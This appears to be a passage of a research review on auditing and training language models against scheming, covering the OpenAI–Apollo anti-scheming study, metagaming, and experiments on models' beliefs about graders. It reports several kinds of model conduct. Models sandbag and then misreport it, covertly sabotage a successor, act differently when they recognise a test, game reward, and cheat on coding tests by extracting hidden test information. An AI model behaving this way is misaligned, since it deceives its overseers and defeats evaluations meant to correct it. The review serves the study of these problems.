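Results on ordinary behaviour are less encouraging. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted in the models. The model Gemma, for instance, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Another AI system saw the transcript and had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It predicted no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including the one that writes descriptions, than with the transcript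 alone. Several of that tool's developers also worked on this study, so unfamiliarity with the tool is unlikely to explain the result.

Karvonen and colleagues think planted problems are easier because they seem out of place in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely connect it to the behaviour. When an edit changed the behaviour, the written descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

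How much studying internals adds also depends on whether the model explains itself faithfully. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted decision rules, found that prompting the model did at least as well as every method based on internals when its explanations were faithful. Auditors can't count on faithful explanations from a model that may be hiding something. Karvonen and colleagues checked a suspected cause by editing the prompt, but auditors can't always do that, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so.

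## Training models against scheming at OpenAI

Nitishinskaya's earliest known paper at OpenAI is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), on scalable oversight. The team trained a GPT-4 model to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. The paper lists five equal contributors, including "Evgenia Nitishinskaya". It came out in mid-2024, so Nitishinskaya was at OpenAI by then, over a year before the anti-scheming study.

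To get hard examples with known answers, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug, and check that an existing critic model missed it at least once in three tries. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the team trained the new critic to write critiques that would rate well. It caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. On mistakes ChatGPT made by itself, contractors preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The critic sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. Contractors working with it reported fewer of these false bugs than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real ones.

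A better grader helps catch errors in a model's work that people overlook, but it helps less when the model behaves well only because it expects to be graded, which was the difficulty in the 2025 study.

### Scheming and covert action

The paper on the 2025 study lists Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research first, Nitishinskaya second and Mikita Balesni third. Their co-authors include Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, and Goldowsky-Dill, who had worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI did most of the model training and supporting engineering, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built the training environments. Nitishinskaya's own part is uncertain because this account divides the credit by organisation.

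To scheme, as Balesni and colleagues describe it, a model must have goals its developers didn't intend, pursue them across many situations, and know enough about its own situation to act on that knowledge. The models of 2025 mostly didn't pursue such goals across many situations. They sometimes deceived people when a situation encouraged it, but the team found no evidence of them working towards longer-term misaligned goals.

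The team therefore measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. In one test, they asked OpenAI's o3 model to judge a transcript of itself sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. They told o3 that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if anyone discovered the sandbagging. In rare cases, o3 recognised the sandbagging, decided that nobody could check its reasoning, and reported that the transcript showed no sandbagging.

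Training against scheming is difficult because a model that has become honest may look the same as one that has learned to hide its scheming better. The team proposed that such training should work in three situations: on tasks far from the training data, when the model can tell whether it is being tested, and when the model already has misaligned goals.

### The specification and the training

The team used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall and reason about a written specification before it acts. Their specification was about half a page to a page long and allowed no exceptions to its rules, even for good ends. The first rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception, whether direct or indirect. Other rules required the model to report violations, to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse and alert someone if it couldn't comply.

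Hobbhahn set out the procedure in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

1. The team wrote simple tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a rule. The right response was to refuse and raise the problem. They added almost identical tasks in which the model could resolve the conflict honestly, so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything.
2. The model attempted the tasks with the specification in its prompt. The team kept the attempts in which it acted openly and reasoned from the specification.
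3. They fine-tuned the model on those attempts with the specification removed from the prompt, so it had to learn the contents.
4. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. The score depended only on what the model did, never on its reasoning.

The last restriction protects the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If developers reward innocent-looking reasoning, the model may learn to produce it regardless of what it does next. Hobbhahn acknowledged that the third step also puts some pressure on the reasoning.

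The team started from the released versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. Both had already been through OpenAI's usual alignment training.

### Results on the 26 evaluations

The training tasks involved only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule, and the models almost stopped doing it. The 26 evaluations covered much more, including sabotage, sandbagging and cheating on coding tasks, in over 180 environments. Different researchers had built the evaluations separately from the training tasks.

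| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model states that it is being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in both models. Software flagged suspicious actions, then about six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged case and counted only those in which the model had clearly stated its intention. This strict count could exaggerate the improvement if the training made models less likely to write down their intentions. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double the figures both before and after training, which suggests that any such effect was small.

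o3's reasoning was harder to read than published excerpts suggest. Even before the anti-scheming training, the model used words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways nobody could fully explain, and its longest chain of thought was about the length of *Macbeth*. Sometimes it considered many options and then took an action with no clear link to that reasoning.

In the remaining failures, the models sometimes ignored the specification and sometimes cited it but lied anyway. Very occasionally they made up a rule, for example by claiming that the first principle required lying.

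The improvement was much smaller on OpenAI's internal Chat Deception evaluation, the one closest to ordinary ChatGPT use. It includes cases such as a model claiming to have improved a user's code when it hasn't. Anti-scheming training cut the deception rate there from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this rate differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the others, and it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

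### Whether the models had recognised the test

A model could do equally well on the evaluations by learning not to deceive people at all or by learning not to deceive them when the task looks like a test of deception. The latter wouldn't help in real use, so the second row of the table is a concern. That row includes only explicit statements, such as that a task is a test of alignment. The team didn't count vaguer remarks, such as that the situation might be a simulation.

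To find out whether this recognition affected behaviour, the team edited o3's chains of thought. When they removed o3's recognition of a test and had the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted a recognition into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So o3 took fewer covert actions partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

This is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The share of runs in which o3 stated that it was being tested rose by 2.2 percentage points, while covert actions fell by 12.6. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in all of those extra runs, most of the fall would remain unexplained. Hobbhahn also thought it very unlikely that awareness explained all of the improvement. However, this reasoning covers only awareness that the models put into words.

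Ordinary training increased awareness much more, from 2.0% to 20.6% during a run of reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In 2025 the team described this run as experimental, but in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya identified it as part of o3's own training. Other companies' models had the same problem. Soon after the study, Hobbhahn reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Apollo's tests 54% of the time on the strictest measure, and said he could no longer trust its scores.

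### A model with a hidden goal

For the third test, the team first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, "GPT-5". The model had no access to the real GPT-5. In test scenarios, it took resources away from GPT-5 or set alignment requirements so high that nobody could deploy GPT-5. It also became much more likely to act covertly on tasks unrelated to GPT-5.

The team then gave this model the usual anti-scheming training. Afterwards, the model attempted sabotage much less often and tended to do it openly. In some runs it announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people afterwards to make sure they knew. But when the team searched harder, they still found situations in which it sabotaged GPT-5 covertly, so the training had not reliably removed the hidden goal.

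This was an easy version of the test because the team did nothing to make the model resist the training. A deceptively aligned model, one that pretends to share its developers' goals in order to protect its own, might recognise the training and fake compliance. Balesni and colleagues state that their work does not cover deceptive alignment. Hobbhahn expected trouble even from a model that was merely good at recognising tests when the training began, because it could work out which answer the trainers wanted and the training would reward it for doing so.

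The team also tested whether the effect would survive further training. They trained the anti-scheming version of o4-mini on coding, using over 100 times as much computing power as the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model cited the specification in 65.8% of cases, down from 81.5%, and more often put finishing the task first.

### Covert actions as a stand-in for scheming

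The team trained models against covert actions and then measured covert actions. When a reader asked why they called this anti-scheming training, a team member replied that willingness to act covertly is a very easy part of the problem, and that if a method can't eliminate even the covert actions people can detect, nobody should expect it to simply work on the harder cases. The team member didn't think the method could be adapted to real scheming and was unenthusiastic about attempts to improve it. In a later comment under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the team also wrote that the aim was to show that the approach "doesn't work for elimination".

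This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it changes how to read the main result. On this view, the 0.4% score matters mostly because it isn't zero. Even a score of zero would have been weak evidence about a model with a coherent long-term plan, because none of the models tested had one.

### Metagaming

Schoen and Nitishinskaya's 2026 post examines where o3's awareness of tests came from. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about oversight or scoring that is not part of the scenario's story, such as when the model wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training, both on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests.

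The released version of o3 had since been through safety training, and the results differed between tests. In one that pushes the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where the model learned that scoring well would stop its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the first test had become honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing its metagaming down. They also checked a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, not specifically from o3, and confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the replies. A commenter under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* presumed this traffic came from newer models and guessed the rate would have been higher around the time of o3.

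*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 forum essay, criticizes the concept on the grounds that a model sees only text, and nothing in the text marks where a scenario's story ends. In the comments, a defender of the post accepted that the concept was loose and could be improved, but argued that it is still clear enough in many transcripts, where the model has a task and starts reasoning about monitors the task never mentions. The critic already agreed that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants.

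### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Both the 2025 study and the metagaming post relied heavily on what models wrote in their reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) instead changed a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores it, and measured how far its behaviour changed as a result. Nitishinskaya led the project at OpenAI and did most of the training.

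The team fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The preferences had to conflict because a model trained only on documents about the grader might infer that its developers want the same thing. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They ran the experiment on two versions of o3 saved at different points in capabilities training, before any safety training.

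| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would show the opposite gap. By the late stage, o3's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The team changed that belief and the behaviour changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a chain of thought that mentions a grader.

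They also tried the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. One of these showed a gap of 86 points in favour of the grader on a trivial matter of coding style, compared with 33 in the original model. But the main result comes from a single training run. The team also had to revise the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that training on the documents hadn't worked.

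Højmark and colleagues connect this to the 2025 study, where anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They suggest that training such a model may only teach it what each setting rewards, which would make training, the usual remedy for bad behaviour, less effective as awareness rises.

### Deception in OpenAI's 2026 models

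The 2025 rates apply to models that OpenAI has since replaced. METR, an independent evaluator, tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Højmark and colleagues report that the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same setup. It hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about tests it wasn't supposed to see.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026 and called the model the world's most intelligent and aligned. Six days later, it expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Apollo, which had also tested the model, said in remarks quoted by the AI publication Transformer that because the model was more aware of being evaluated, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not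 provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

Reading the model's reasoning also helps less than it did with o3. Transformer reports a drastic reduction in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought, and quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to catch the model sandbagging covertly. The strict 2025 count included only cases where the model had stated its intention, so it would be hard to repeat on such a model. OpenAI still aims to preserve this kind of monitoring, but now also stresses the need for ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.
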